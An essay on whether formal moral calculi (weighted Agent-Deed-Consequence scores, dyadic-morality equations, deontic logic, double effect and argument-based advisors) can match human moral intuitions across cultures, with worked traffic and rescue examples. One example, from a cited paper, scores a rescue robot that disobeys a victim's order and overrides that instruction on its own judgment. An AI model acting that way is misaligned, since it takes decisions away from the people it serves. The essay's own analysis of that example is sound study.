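# Whether formal moral calculi can align AI ethical judgments with human intuitions across cultures

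## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A formal moral calculus is an explicit numerical or logical procedure that takes a described situation and returns a moral verdict or score. It may be a formula that adds up the good and bad features of an act, or a set of rules from which a program derives what is forbidden. Such procedures come mostly from machine ethics, which tries to build moral principles into machines. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025), in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, mention a version of Kant's ethics in deontic logic (a logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden) and a formalization of utilitarian principles. The neighbouring field of AI alignment is concerned with whether a machine that acts on its own will pursue what people value. The claim at issue combines the two fields. It holds that an AI system built on a formal moral calculus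 whose contents are set by data from several groups of people can match what people in different cultures find right and wrong.

At least one project comes close to this. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds work on how high-school students, professional moral philosophers and lay people make judgments about traffic. The project is meant to end with a prototype "ethical algorithm" in a driving simulator. Its formulas come from the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, which combines evaluations of the agent, the deed and the outcome into a moral judgment.

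### A yellow light on the school run

*Morality on the road* (2025) reports a vignette experiment, in which philosophers judged versions of a short case whose features the researchers varied systematically. In the case, a parent is driving a child to school, ten minutes late, when the traffic light ahead turns yellow. The main road looks empty. The eight versions varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether the parent stopped or accelerated to beat the red light, and whether the child arrived on time or missed school after a minor accident.

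A toy calculus for the case could give each feature +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, multiply each value by a weight that sets how much the feature counts, and add the results. With all weights at 1, the caring parent who accelerates and arrives on time scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which is above zero, so the act is acceptable. Raising the weight of the deed to 3 changes the score to 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which makes the same act unacceptable.

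The structure of a calculus, as distinct from its weights, is the set of features it takes in and the way it combines them. A rule that condemns every attempt to beat the light, regardless of the parent's motives or the outcome, has a different structure from the sum above. So does a formula in which a bad outcome counts for more when the parent is abusive. *Morality on the road* found interaction effects, in which the influence of one feature depends on the value of another, so a plain sum may be too simple even for the school-run example.

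A moral intuition is a quick, confident moral judgment made without deliberate reasoning. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) characterize it by its moral content, automaticity and strength. Someone who hears that the abusive parent sped up and crashed, and immediately feels sure that this was wrong, has a moral intuition. A guess doesn't qualify because it lacks confidence, nor does a wish for a shorter commute, which has no moral content. Studies do not always isolate intuitions in this sense. For example, *Morality on the road* asked participants to consider all the circumstances before rating a case, which invites some deliberation.

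A stakeholder group is a set of people with a shared role or interest in a system. For a self-driving car that takes children to school, the groups would include parents, pedestrians, engineers and the city's traffic office. Their interests can conflict. Cecchini and colleagues observe that governments may want to protect pedestrians and cyclists, while manufacturers have a financial reason to put their own customers first. A stakeholder group can include people from several cultures. Drivers in Brazil and Japan, for example, belong to one stakeholder group and two cultures. A dataset can also include many stakeholder groups from a single country.

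### Four ways for the claim to fail

The claim bundles four assertions, and each can be false while the others are true.

The most basic claim is that a calculus can reproduce people's verdicts in at least one population. This fails if people respond to something the calculus leaves out, such as the child's fear as the car speeds up, or combine features in a way the formula cannot express.

Another claim is that the calculus works across cultures. The strong version says that the same weights work everywhere, while the weaker version says that the structure stays the same but each culture has its own weights. The weaker version is easier to satisfy but less informative, because a formula with enough adjustable weights will fit almost any set of verdicts. A fair test therefore needs cases that the researchers did not use to set the weights.

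Combining the groups' weights is a further problem, because a car needs one setting and the groups may want different ones. Suppose drivers give the deed a weight of 1 and pedestrians give it 5, with the other weights at 1. Drivers then accept the caring parent's dash through the yellow light (a score of 1) and pedestrians reject it (−3). Averaging the two deed weights gives 3 and a score of −1, so the combined setting rejects the dash. It does so even if drivers far outnumber pedestrians, because the average counts each group once.

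Finally, an AI system that uses the calculus has to give the verdicts people would give in new cases. Before it can calculate anything, it needs the morally important features of the case. Readers of a vignette are told that the parent is caring, but a car has only sensor data, from which such features must be extracted. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models, AI systems that learn from large bodies of text, identify these features. On published vignettes, human raters preferred the answers of four models to those of lay people, and no model did worse than lay people. On twelve new scenarios that mixed the important features with irrelevant details, three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are old, but it is still true that whoever writes a vignette has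 already done part of the work of selecting what matters morally.

### Where the values come from

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) distinguishes top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches to building machines that act morally. In a top-down approach, people choose principles and engineers encode them before the machine acts. For example, a committee might decide that a self-driving car must always obey traffic law, and the car would then stop at a yellow light whenever it safely could. But rules cannot anticipate every situation, and experts who agree on a principle such as justice often disagree about what it requires.

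A bottom-up approach draws the values from people's judgments or behaviour, for example from thousands of ratings of drivers at traffic lights. This gives ordinary people a say, but it also includes their prejudices, and a majority's views can override a minority's. Hybrid methods try to combine the benefits of both approaches. Cecchini and colleagues describe two. In one, by Umbrello and van de Poel, experts turn stakeholders' values into design requirements. In the other, by Savulescu and colleagues, policymakers screen public attitudes for bias and look for overlap with the major ethical theories. Cecchini and colleagues themselves propose collecting intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias.

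A calculus with weights taken from survey data is also a hybrid, because the designer chooses the structure and the public's answers determine the weights. More data therefore cannot repair a bad structure, such as a formula with no term for the child's fear.

Cecchini and colleagues also separate value setting, which is deciding which values a system should follow, from value implementation, which is building them in. If a car runs a red light because its camera misread the colour, the fault is in implementation, but if it works as designed on weights that pedestrians would never have accepted, the fault is in value setting. The two tasks are not fully independent. Vishwanath and Slavkovik remark that current AI is arguably utilitarian by design, since training maximizes an objective. Choosing a summed score with no upper limit on benefits also takes a side on a moral question before anyone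 is asked about weights, because it lets a large enough benefit outweigh any wrong.

### Four meanings of "match"

In the weakest useful sense of "match", a system gives the same verdict as most people on whether an act is acceptable. A stricter test is whether it ranks cases in the same order from best to worst. Neither guarantees the other. If people accept six of the eight school-run versions and a calculus accepts only the top four, two of its verdicts are wrong even if its ranking is perfect. A system can also reject two crashes, as people do, but be wrong about which is worse. The ranking is enough for a car that must choose between two manoeuvres, but a program that flags misconduct has to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable acts in the right place.

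Distributional match means that a model's answers match the spread of people's answers as well as the majority answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) lists this as one of three goals for AI in a society where people disagree; the others are to present the whole range of reasonable answers and to adopt a particular perspective on request. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) write the condition as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g). For a question x and a group of people g, the model should give each answer y about as often as the people in g do.

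The following invented figures show how much this can differ from agreement with the majority. A hundred people judge five versions of the school run, and a system answers each version a hundred times.

| Version | People answering "acceptable" | System answering "acceptable" | Same verdict as majority? | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring parent stops, child on time | 95 | 100 | Yes | 5 |
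| Caring parent accelerates, child on time | 60 | 100 | Yes | 40 |
| Abusive parent stops, child on time | 55 | 100 | Yes | 45 |
| Caring parent accelerates, minor accident | 40 | 0 | Yes | 40 |
| Abusive parent accelerates, minor accident | 5 | 0 | Yes | 5 |

The system agrees with the majority every time, but the share of its answers that call an act acceptable differs from the share of people who do by an average of 27 percentage points. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure and found a similar pattern in real language models, which matched people closely where people agreed and less closely where they were split. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also found that models tended to settle on one recommendation where people still disagreed.

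A model can match the overall distribution of human answers and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers gets the overall 50/50 split exactly right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Similarly, a model that matches "humanity" overall could be wrong about every culture in the sample. Matching the distribution is also not always desirable. It suits a system that many people consult for advice, but a self-driving car at a yellow light has to take one action, and nobody would want it to choose at random because people are split 60/40.

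The most demanding sense of alignment is a match in reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and select the grounds for many of their verdicts. Three leading models agreed with the human majority on 88 to 89% of the cases. In one case, a driver who ought to pay at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three human judges on this case marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. The same difference appeared across the other cases about duties and excuses. When judges could pick several moral principles for such a case, the overlap between people and models was only 0.235 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because the overlap among the people themselves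 was only 0.265. The study also had only five human judges, all with a broadly Central European background.

The reasons behind a judgment matter because they determine how new cases are judged. Suppose one calculus penalizes breaking a traffic rule and another penalizes danger. They give the same verdicts on a busy road but different ones on an empty road, where breaking the rule endangers no one. An explicit calculus is easier to check because anyone can see which feature produced the score. With a language model, researchers have only the reasons in its output, which may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

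### What each kind of evidence can show

Vignette experiments are the best way to find out which features change a judgment, because the researcher can vary one and hold the rest constant. They bear mainly on structure. Cecchini and colleagues concede that responses to artificial cases may not reflect what people value in real life, and that many findings in the field have failed to replicate. Samples can also be narrow. *Morality on the road* analysed answers from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, recruited through a philosophy mailing list and North American departments, and left other cultures to future work.

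Surveys across countries test whether moral verdicts found in one country hold in others. They are less able to explain why verdicts differ, since two populations may give different weights to the same features, attend to different features, or read the question differently. Fitting a model to human data measures how much of the variation in verdicts a given formula captures, though several formulas can fit equally well and then give different verdicts on a new case. Research on combining judgments is partly mathematical, and a proof about a voting rule holds regardless of the data, but it cannot determine which groups deserve a vote.

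Tests of language models measure how closely the answers of systems in use match human answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that report such tests and concluded that most check for agreement with human judgments on carefully curated scenarios. That agreement can be fragile. UAB Reporter (2026), describing a *Nature* paper by Google DeepMind scientists and academic colleagues, reports that models reversed their answers when a multiple-choice question became an open one. Language models also do not normally work from an explicit moral formula, so a model that matches people well is evidence that matching is possible, and perhaps that it does not require a calculus.

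People's moral intuitions may be wrong, so we need philosophical argument to address whether an AI system should follow them at all, which measurement cannot determine.

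## Formulas that score an action by weighted features

The ADC model behind the school-run experiment was originally meant to explain how people form quick moral judgments. In *The ADC of moral judgment*, Dubljević and Racine (2014) proposed that people rely on three mental shortcuts, which assess the person as a role model, the action, and its consequences. Each produces a positive or negative value, and the mind rapidly combines the three into an intuition. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* gives a simple case in which a courageous woman jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby and everyone survives. All three values are positive, so observers should approve.

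Each component corresponds to a tradition in moral philosophy, as *Deciphering moral intuition* explains. Virtue ethics concerns character and intentions, deontology concerns duties and forbidden acts, and consequentialism concerns the balance of harms and gains. A designer who doesn't know which tradition is right can therefore use the model to include all three. *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recommended the model for self-driving cars instead of a single moral system such as utilitarianism.

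Positive and negative values settle only the easy cases. *Morality on the road* contrasts a careful ambulance driver whose patient recovers with a terrorist who rams pedestrians, and concedes that mixed cases are harder to rate. A machine needs an answer for those too. Pflanzer and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, supplied a formula:

M = (A × W_A) + (D × W_D) + (C × W_C)

A, D and C are ratings from 1 to 5 for the agent, the deed and the consequences of a proposed action. The AI assigns them, using definitions and examples from the three moral theories. The weights W_A, W_D and W_C add up to 1, and the programmer or user sets them. M is therefore a weighted average, also between 1 and 5, and the option with the highest M is the best. The formula only evaluates options, so another part of the system has to generate them.

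Pflanzer and colleagues hope that adjustable weights will let developers avoid debating which moral theory is correct. If all the weight is on C (consequences), for example, the formula ranks options only by their results. Whoever chooses the weights has to justify them, which keeps a human accountable.

### A robot in a collapsed building

Pflanzer and colleagues illustrate the formula with a rescue robot. Part of a building has collapsed and the rest could fall at any moment. The robot finds a conscious person whose leg is stuck under debris and an unconscious person with a bleeding head wound. Two more victims are deeper in the wreckage, but the robot cannot know this.

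In the first scenario, the robot amputates without consent and takes both people out immediately. They recover, but the other two victims are lost. In the second, the robot obtains consent for the amputation and suggests searching further, but the conscious person orders it to take the two of them out first. It obeys, and the result is the same. In the third, the robot obtains consent but disobeys the order, continues the search and saves all four.

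| Scenario | A | D | C | M if W_C = 0.4, others 0.3 | M if W_C = 0.6, others 0.2 | M if W_A = 0.6, others 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No consent, leaves with two | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 2. Consent, obeys, leaves with two | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 3. Consent, disobeys, saves four | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Pflanzer and colleagues give the scores for consequence weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the third scenario wins at both. The last column adds a setting that favours the agent, and the second scenario wins. Subtracting one score from the other shows where the change happens:

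M₃ − M₂ = (4 − 5)W_A + (4 − 4)W_D + (5 − 3)W_C = 2W_C − W_A

The robot should obey and leave if the agent weight is more than twice the consequence weight. The deed weight does not affect the choice because both scenarios have the same deed rating. Whether the robot goes back for two people therefore depends on how much the designer values obedience relative to results.

The ratings matter as much as the weights, and the paper describes its ratings as arbitrary. It gives the amputation a deed rating of 4 both with and without consent, which many doctors would dispute. If the lack of consent reduced the rating to 1, the first scenario would score 2.7 instead of 3.6 at a consequence weight of 0.4.

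Assigning a feature to a different component can also change the result. The paper treats the robot's disobedience in the third scenario as a flaw in the agent, but it could just as well be a flaw in the deed. The ratings would then be 5, 3 and 5. At the weights in the last column, the third scenario would score 4.6 and beat the second again, although the robot did the same things. The paper also does some double counting, because it explains the second scenario's deed rating partly by the robot's failure to save more people, which the consequence rating already covers.

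An AI that uses the formula therefore has to make three moral judgments before it can calculate a moral verdict, so the formula doesn't derive that verdict from neutral facts.

The robot also has to rate consequences without knowing the outcome. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the system could predict the consequences or that people could rate them afterwards. Only a prediction helps the robot decide. Suppose leaving at once has a consequence rating of 3, while searching has a rating of 5 if it succeeds and 1 if the building falls on everyone. If the search succeeds with probability p, its expected rating is 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p. With the other ratings unchanged, searching scores higher than leaving if p is above about 58% at a consequence weight of 0.6, and above about 69% at a weight of 0.4. The choice then depends at least as much on the robot's estimate of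 the chance of collapse as on its ethical weights.

### Settings for a self-driving car

In *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, Cecchini and Dubljević (2025) adapt the model to automated driving. They identify driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk as the main components of moral judgment in traffic, and suggest separate ethical settings for each.

In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) base the agent component on driving style instead of character. They explain that automated vehicles are not moral agents in the human sense, but that their goals and their ways of accelerating, braking and interacting with others work somewhat like intentions and character. A car that follows cyclists too closely would get a low agent rating even if it never broke a rule or hit anyone. The deed component covers speed limits, signals and right of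 way, though they think public acceptance also depends on some flexibility in exceptional circumstances.

The distribution of risk is the biggest change from the rescue example, where the ratings depended on who survived. A car in ordinary traffic deals mostly with small risks, and it matters who bears them. Suppose one manoeuvre exposes a passenger and a cyclist each to a two-in-a-million chance of injury, while another exposes the cyclist to a four-in-a-million chance and the passenger to none. The expected number of injuries is the same, so a consequence rating based on the total would treat the two manoeuvres as equal, even though the second is worse for the cyclist. With a separate setting for risk distribution, someone has to decide openly how much that difference counts, and cyclists and car manufacturers may well disagree.

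Separate settings don't remove conflicts between the components. Crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room reduces the cyclist's risk but breaks a rule, so the car still needs weights or an order of priority.

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) argue in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* that the ADC model is too coarse, because it often doesn't specify what to consider within each component. They propose an "ethical goal function", which in its simplest form is still a weighted sum, but with more and narrower terms: U(x) = Σ w_i u_i(A_i(x)). Each A_i is an attribute of the situation x, such as physical harm to a pedestrian. The function u_i converts the amount of harm into a value, and w_i is the weight given to that value.

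Gros and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how relevant 11 attributes were in life-or-death and everyday traffic scenarios. The relevance of physical harm, psychological harm, the legality of the car's action and damage to the car differed significantly between the two kinds of scenario. They conclude that the weights may need to change with how critical the situation is. The participants were all under 35 and recruited on a campus, and a relevance rating is not the same as a weight. Still, if the result holds more widely, one fixed set of weights will not suit both a near-collision and a search for a parking space.

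### What a sum cannot express

In a weighted sum, raising one feature's rating by a given amount always changes the score by the same amount, whatever the other ratings are. Raising the consequence rating from 3 to 5 adds 2W_C whether the rescuer is kind or cruel. The formula therefore can't represent interaction effects such as those in *Morality on the road*. Some features also count for one action and against another. Careful planning counts in favour of a rescuer and against a poisoner, but a sum with one weight for planning has to raise both scores or lower both.

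One repair is to add products of ratings. With an extra term W_AC × A × C, each additional point of consequence adds W_C + (W_AC × A) to the score, so how much the outcome matters depends on the agent. Another is to let the weights vary with the situation, as Gros and colleagues suggest, which also adds interactions.

These repairs make the formula harder to refute, because each adds adjustable numbers. For the eight versions of the school run, a full formula would have a constant, three weights, three terms for pairs of components and one term for all three together. With eight adjustable numbers for eight average ratings, it would fit the averages perfectly whatever people had answered.

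Absolute prohibitions are a separate problem. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* points out that many deontological theories never permit certain acts, whatever the consequences. But in a weighted sum, a good enough result can usually compensate for a bad deed. Suppose the robot amputates without consent, now with a deed rating of 1, and then saves all four people, for ratings of 4, 1 and 5. At a consequence weight of 0.6 this scores 4.0 and beats the obedient rescue of two people, which scores 3.6. At a weight of 0.4 it loses by 3.5 to 3.9, so the ban on amputating without consent holds only at the lower weight.

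A designer could make the deed decisive by giving it a weight above 0.8. If ratings are whole numbers, a one-point difference in the deed's rating then outweighs the largest possible differences in the other two components combined. But this is true anywhere on the scale, so the gap between a good deed and a very good one would also outweigh any difference in the number of lives saved. The formula would also rank one option first even if all of them were forbidden.

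The formula also conflicts with the paper's description of the model, in which moral judgments are negative if any component is negative. Under the formula, an action with ratings of 5, 1 and 5 scores 4.2 at a consequence weight of 0.6. That is higher than the score for the obedient rescue, which has no component rated below 3.

A better repair is to apply the prohibitions first and use the sum only to choose among the remaining options. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* proposes a fixed sequence of five steps for selecting a trajectory, with duties and thresholds as well as weightings that designers can adjust. *Response* (2018), which defends weighted models of people's decisions in a virtual-reality driving study, similarly suggests that because the numbers in such models are easy to interpret, designers can impose higher-level rules on them or remove factors that conflict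 with the law or a moral theory. For example, a designer could remove a pedestrian's age from the calculation even if the data showed that people took it into account.

*Response* also gives a reason not to rely on categorical rules alone. On a real road, the relevant factors vary in degree and probability, so a purely categorical system would miss some combinations, draw arbitrary boundaries or become too large to understand. For example, almost every manoeuvre near a pavement puts pedestrians at some risk, so someone has to decide how much risk a rule against endangering them should allow.

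The ratings still depend on moral judgment. Detailed scales with agreed examples would make them more consistent, and narrower attributes would replace broad questions, such as how good an outcome was, with specific ones, such as how badly a pedestrian was hurt. But people who disagree about the importance of consent would also disagree about where to put it on the scale.

### Multiplying instead of adding

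Dyadic morality is the theory that people judge wrongness by seeing an intentional agent harm a vulnerable victim. The psychologist Kurt Gray and collaborators developed it, and Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, put it into equations that a computer could use. The main one is:

W = k(A × P × H)^α

W is perceived wrongness. A now stands for how intentional the agent seems, P for how vulnerable the victim seems, and H for how far the act seems to cause harm. The factor k depends on the kind of act and is high for acts such as breaking a sacred taboo. The exponent α determines how strongly people react as the product grows.

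Because the factors are multiplied, extra vulnerability adds more wrongness when the harm is intentional, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. People don't think it wrong to damage a rock, even deliberately, because a rock can't suffer and P is therefore zero. When no factor is zero, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: log W = log k + α(log A + log P + log H). So for acts with the same k, the formula ranks cases exactly as an equally weighted sum of the logarithms would.

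Before calculating W, a program has to adjust the inputs as people supposedly do. Varshney describes three such adjustments, which he calls operators.

The typecasting operator reflects a tendency to see someone as either an agent or a victim. People who see a villain as powerful find it hard to sympathize with the villain's suffering, and they tend to excuse what victims do under duress. Varshney writes this as A ∝ 1/P. Read literally, with A for the agent and P for the victim, this would make A × P constant, so neither intention nor vulnerability would affect wrongness. The paper's explanation, however, concerns two perceptions of the same person. A working program would therefore have to give each person both an intention score and a vulnerability score, and apply the constraint to each person's two scores.

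The completion operator fills in a missing party. If an act seems wrong but has no obvious victim, people may think of society or the environment as the victim. If someone suffers and nobody is clearly responsible, they may blame the government, God or fate.

The third operator, valence-dependent inference, raises the perceived intention when the outcome is bad. In Varshney's example, a chief executive starts a profitable programme knowing that it will affect the environment, without caring how. People tend to say that the executive harmed the environment intentionally if the effect is bad, but not that the executive helped it intentionally if the effect is good. Varshney represents this by a function g of the outcome and the original intention, but doesn't specify g, so a programmer would have to estimate it from data.

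People also check whether the harm would have happened without the agent's intention. If it would have, they regard it as a tragedy rather than a wrong.

The formula allows only one agent and one victim, so cases with more people have to be simplified. Varshney treats a firing squad as a single agent and divides the group's intention by the number of members, so each of five shooters gets a fifth. The theory divides vulnerability among victims in the same way. If a factory pollutes a river that thousands of people use, each person's perceived vulnerability approaches zero, which Varshney connects to the finding that outrage fades as the number of victims grows. An AI system that copied this pattern would give each victim of a large disaster very little weight. When one person tells another to harm a third, the theory adds the wrongness of two separate pairs, though people often treat the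 middle person as a tool and blame the one who gave the order.

### One computation for all cultures

Varshney claims that people everywhere have exactly the same "mental computer" and reach different moral verdicts only because they perceive intention, vulnerability and causation differently. If this is right, a single formula could work across cultures, and designers would only need to measure local perceptions.

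Suppose a factory manager knowingly pollutes a remote river. On a scale from 0 to 5, people in two communities rate both intention and causation 4. People in the first community see the river as a living thing that can suffer and rate its vulnerability 4, while people in the second rate it 0. With k and α both set to 1, the same formula gives a wrongness score of 64 for the first community and 0 for the second.

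Varshney suggests that a language model prompted with a description of the community could estimate such perceptions, and that a conventional program could then do the calculation. He warns that the models' training data biases them toward Western perspectives. He also advises against averaging perceptions across the world, because the average of a young Tokyo city-dweller's perceptions and a Peruvian farmer's would not describe how either of them sees things.

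Later parts of the paper weaken the claim. Varshney allows the strength of typecasting to vary between communities and describes α as a cultural value, so cultures can differ in the computation as well as in its inputs. This leaves only the weaker cross-cultural claim that cultures share a structure but not its parameters.

The effect of α also depends on the rating scale. Varshney associates a value above 1 with communities that react strongly even to minor events. In the river example, an α of 1.5 raises the first community's score from 64 to 512. But if the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each 4 becomes 0.8, and the same exponent lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.37. Two communities that differ only in α would still rank acts with the same k in the same order, though they could disagree about which acts were bad enough to forbid.

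The paper offers no new evidence. Varshney presents it as a mathematical version of an existing theory and refers readers to Gray's publications for the empirical support. The completion operator makes the claim about cultures particularly hard to test. If a community condemns an act that seems to have no victim, a defender of the theory can always reply that its members must perceive one. A fair test would measure perceptions separately from verdicts, by asking some people in each culture how much the parties intend and suffer, and asking others how wrong the act is. If one formula with one set of parameters predicted the second group's answers from the first group's in every culture, that would strongly support a shared computation. The claim would be false if people with the same perceptions still gave different verdicts.

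## Logics that derive moral verdicts from rules

A logical calculus applies fixed steps of inference to rules and facts written as formulas. It proves that an act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden instead of giving it a score. Good consequences don't change a proven prohibition unless a rule provides for them.

### Obligations as formulas

Logicians shorten deontic logic's operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden to O, P and F. If ¬ stands for "not", O is enough to define the other two:

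Fp = O¬p

Pp = ¬O¬p

An act is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if there is no such obligation.

Suppose a traffic code obliges cars to stop at a red light, and a car's camera detects red. The rule and the fact together imply an obligation to stop, written O(stop). Stopping entails not driving through, and in standard deontic logic an obligation extends to whatever the obligatory act entails. This gives O(¬drive through), which is equivalent to the prohibition F(drive through). If a child on board is late for school, that cannot affect the verdict, because lateness is not a premise in the proof. If the car drives through anyway, the logic represents the violation by including both that fact and the prohibition, which do not contradict each other.

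*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) reviews the weaknesses of standard deontic logic. One is Ross's paradox, in which "you ought to mail the letter" implies "you ought to mail or burn the letter". Conflicting duties are a bigger problem for a system that serves several groups. The logic assumes that nobody is ever obliged both to do something and not to do it. If one group's rules oblige a device to call the police and another group's oblige it not to, the premises contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

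Ordinary rules have exceptions, as when a police officer waves a car through a red light, so researchers often use nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

### Double effect as a set of conditions

The doctrine of double effect, an old ethical principle, can permit harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turned the doctrine into conditions that a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) can check. They used the deontic cognitive event calculus, which combines a logic of events over time with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do.

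Mental states need their own operators because ordinary logic lets us replace a name with any other name for the same thing. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. Replacing "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" would wrongly prove that the detective does know it. Intentions raise the same problem.

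An act complies with the doctrine if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The act is not itself forbidden.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set threshold.
3. The agent intends at least one of the good effects, and the balance stays above the threshold without the good effects that the agent does not intend.
4. The agent intends none of the bad effects.
5. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

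A further condition is that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left this condition for later work because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

The conditions were tested on two trolley cases. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot get out of the way. In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing someone in front of it, which will kill that person. Each death has a utility of −1, and the threshold is 0.5.

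| Condition | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Act not forbidden | Met | Met |
| Net good above 0.5 | Met: 2 − 1 = 1 | Met: 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Good effect intended | Met | Met |
| Harm not intended | Met | Met |
| Harm not a means | Met | Not met |
| Complies with the doctrine | Yes | No |

The formula repeats the sum in the second row for every moment up to a chosen time horizon, so a longer horizon makes the same threshold easier to pass. This logic therefore contains a small scoring formula, and someone still has to choose the utilities, threshold and horizon. A high score cannot make up for failing another condition, so pushing one person would fail even if it saved a million.

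The last condition separates the two cases. The program checks it by deleting every formula that mentions the things involved in the harm and testing whether the good effect still follows. The switch still saves the two people even without the person on the side track, so that person's death is a side effect. In the other case, nothing stops the trolley without the person who is pushed, so the death is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this definition "far from perfect" because it can give odd results when the same object is involved in both effects.

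The conditions about intention matter less to the verdicts. The researchers gave the agent an obligation to save the two people, and under the calculus, an agent that knows the situation and believes it has this obligation intends to fulfil it. They gave it no obligation to kill, so the program derives no intention to kill in either case.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite experiments by Hauser and colleagues in which a large number of participants followed the doctrine regardless of their background or ethical outlook. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated two of the 19 trolley problems used in those experiments, and they knew in advance which verdicts they wanted. Their simulations show that a computer can derive the familiar pattern, but not that the calculus would predict people's answers to the other 17 problems.

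The program has trouble with at least one of the other cases, Hauser's third, in which a switch sends the trolley onto a loop where one person's body stops it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that people tend to accept this, although the death is a means. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a "doctrine of triple effect" for such cases, which allows harm as a means if the agent does not intend it. But without its fifth condition, the program would also permit the push, because the push fails no other condition. To match people's judgments in all three cases, the program would need a finer account of intention.

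### Do people share such rules?

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, drew on Noam Chomsky's theory of language to propose that the human mind already contains a calculus of this kind. Speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail argues that people judge acts in a similar way. On this view, the mind first works out who did what, what caused what and what the agent intended. It then applies unconscious rules, including a prohibition on intentional battery and a version of the principle of double effect.

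The main evidence is the trolley pattern and the fact that most people who show it cannot explain it. Mikhail also argues that children learn to distinguish intended harm from side effects with little explicit teaching, which would suggest that some of the structure is innate. If he is right, a designer could hope to find one structure underlying the moral codes of different cultures, much as Chomsky looked for one underlying different languages.

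Critics dispute both the rules and the comparison with language. The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes much of people's resistance to pushing someone onto the track to an emotional reaction against using physical force. His explanation and double effect diverge if a switch instead drops the person through a trapdoor. The death is still a means, so double effect forbids it as firmly as the push, but Greene's account predicts that people will object less. Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob doubt that concepts from grammar add much to the study of moral judgment or moral diversity. Even a rule that everyone follows need not be innate, because people everywhere could learn it from similar experiences.

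An AI designer could use double effect without settling this dispute, since a calculus may predict verdicts without copying how people reach them. But if Mikhail is wrong, the claim that one rule system fits all cultures would lose its main theoretical support and would then have to rest on trolley data from many countries. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call Mikhail's version of the doctrine one of the first careful treatments, but not formal enough to automate.

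### A smart home with three sets of norms

Double effect sets the same conditions for everybody, whereas *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes a system for stakeholders who disagree. Each stakeholder group supplies its own norms, and the system, later named the Jiminy advisor, builds arguments from them.

Their example is a smart home that monitors air quality and detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the legal system have all supplied norms, which produce these arguments:

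| Argument | Source | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Bad behaviour is a matter for the parents, so once they know, don't call the police | B |
| B | Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is acting illegally, so call the police | A, C |
| C | Manufacturer | Protect customers' privacy unless the law requires a report, so don't call the police | B |
| D | Child | Medical use does not count as illegal | B |
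| E | Observation | The smoking is recreational | D |

A "semantics" is a rule for choosing which arguments to accept together. Liao and colleagues use one in which no accepted argument may attack another, and the accepted arguments must counterattack anything that attacks one of them. The set also can't be part of a larger set that meets both conditions. Nothing attacks E, so E is accepted and D is rejected. This leaves two acceptable sets, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. Only the first leads to a call to the police.

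A more cautious semantics would accept only E, since A and B attack each other and nothing else breaks the tie. This would establish that the smoking was recreational but not what the home should do about it. A majority poll would favour the family and the manufacturer by two to one, but Liao and colleagues explicitly reject that method.

They choose between the two sets of arguments by ranking values. Their ranking, from most to least important, is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. The arguments for calling the police promote legality and health, while those against promote responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health.

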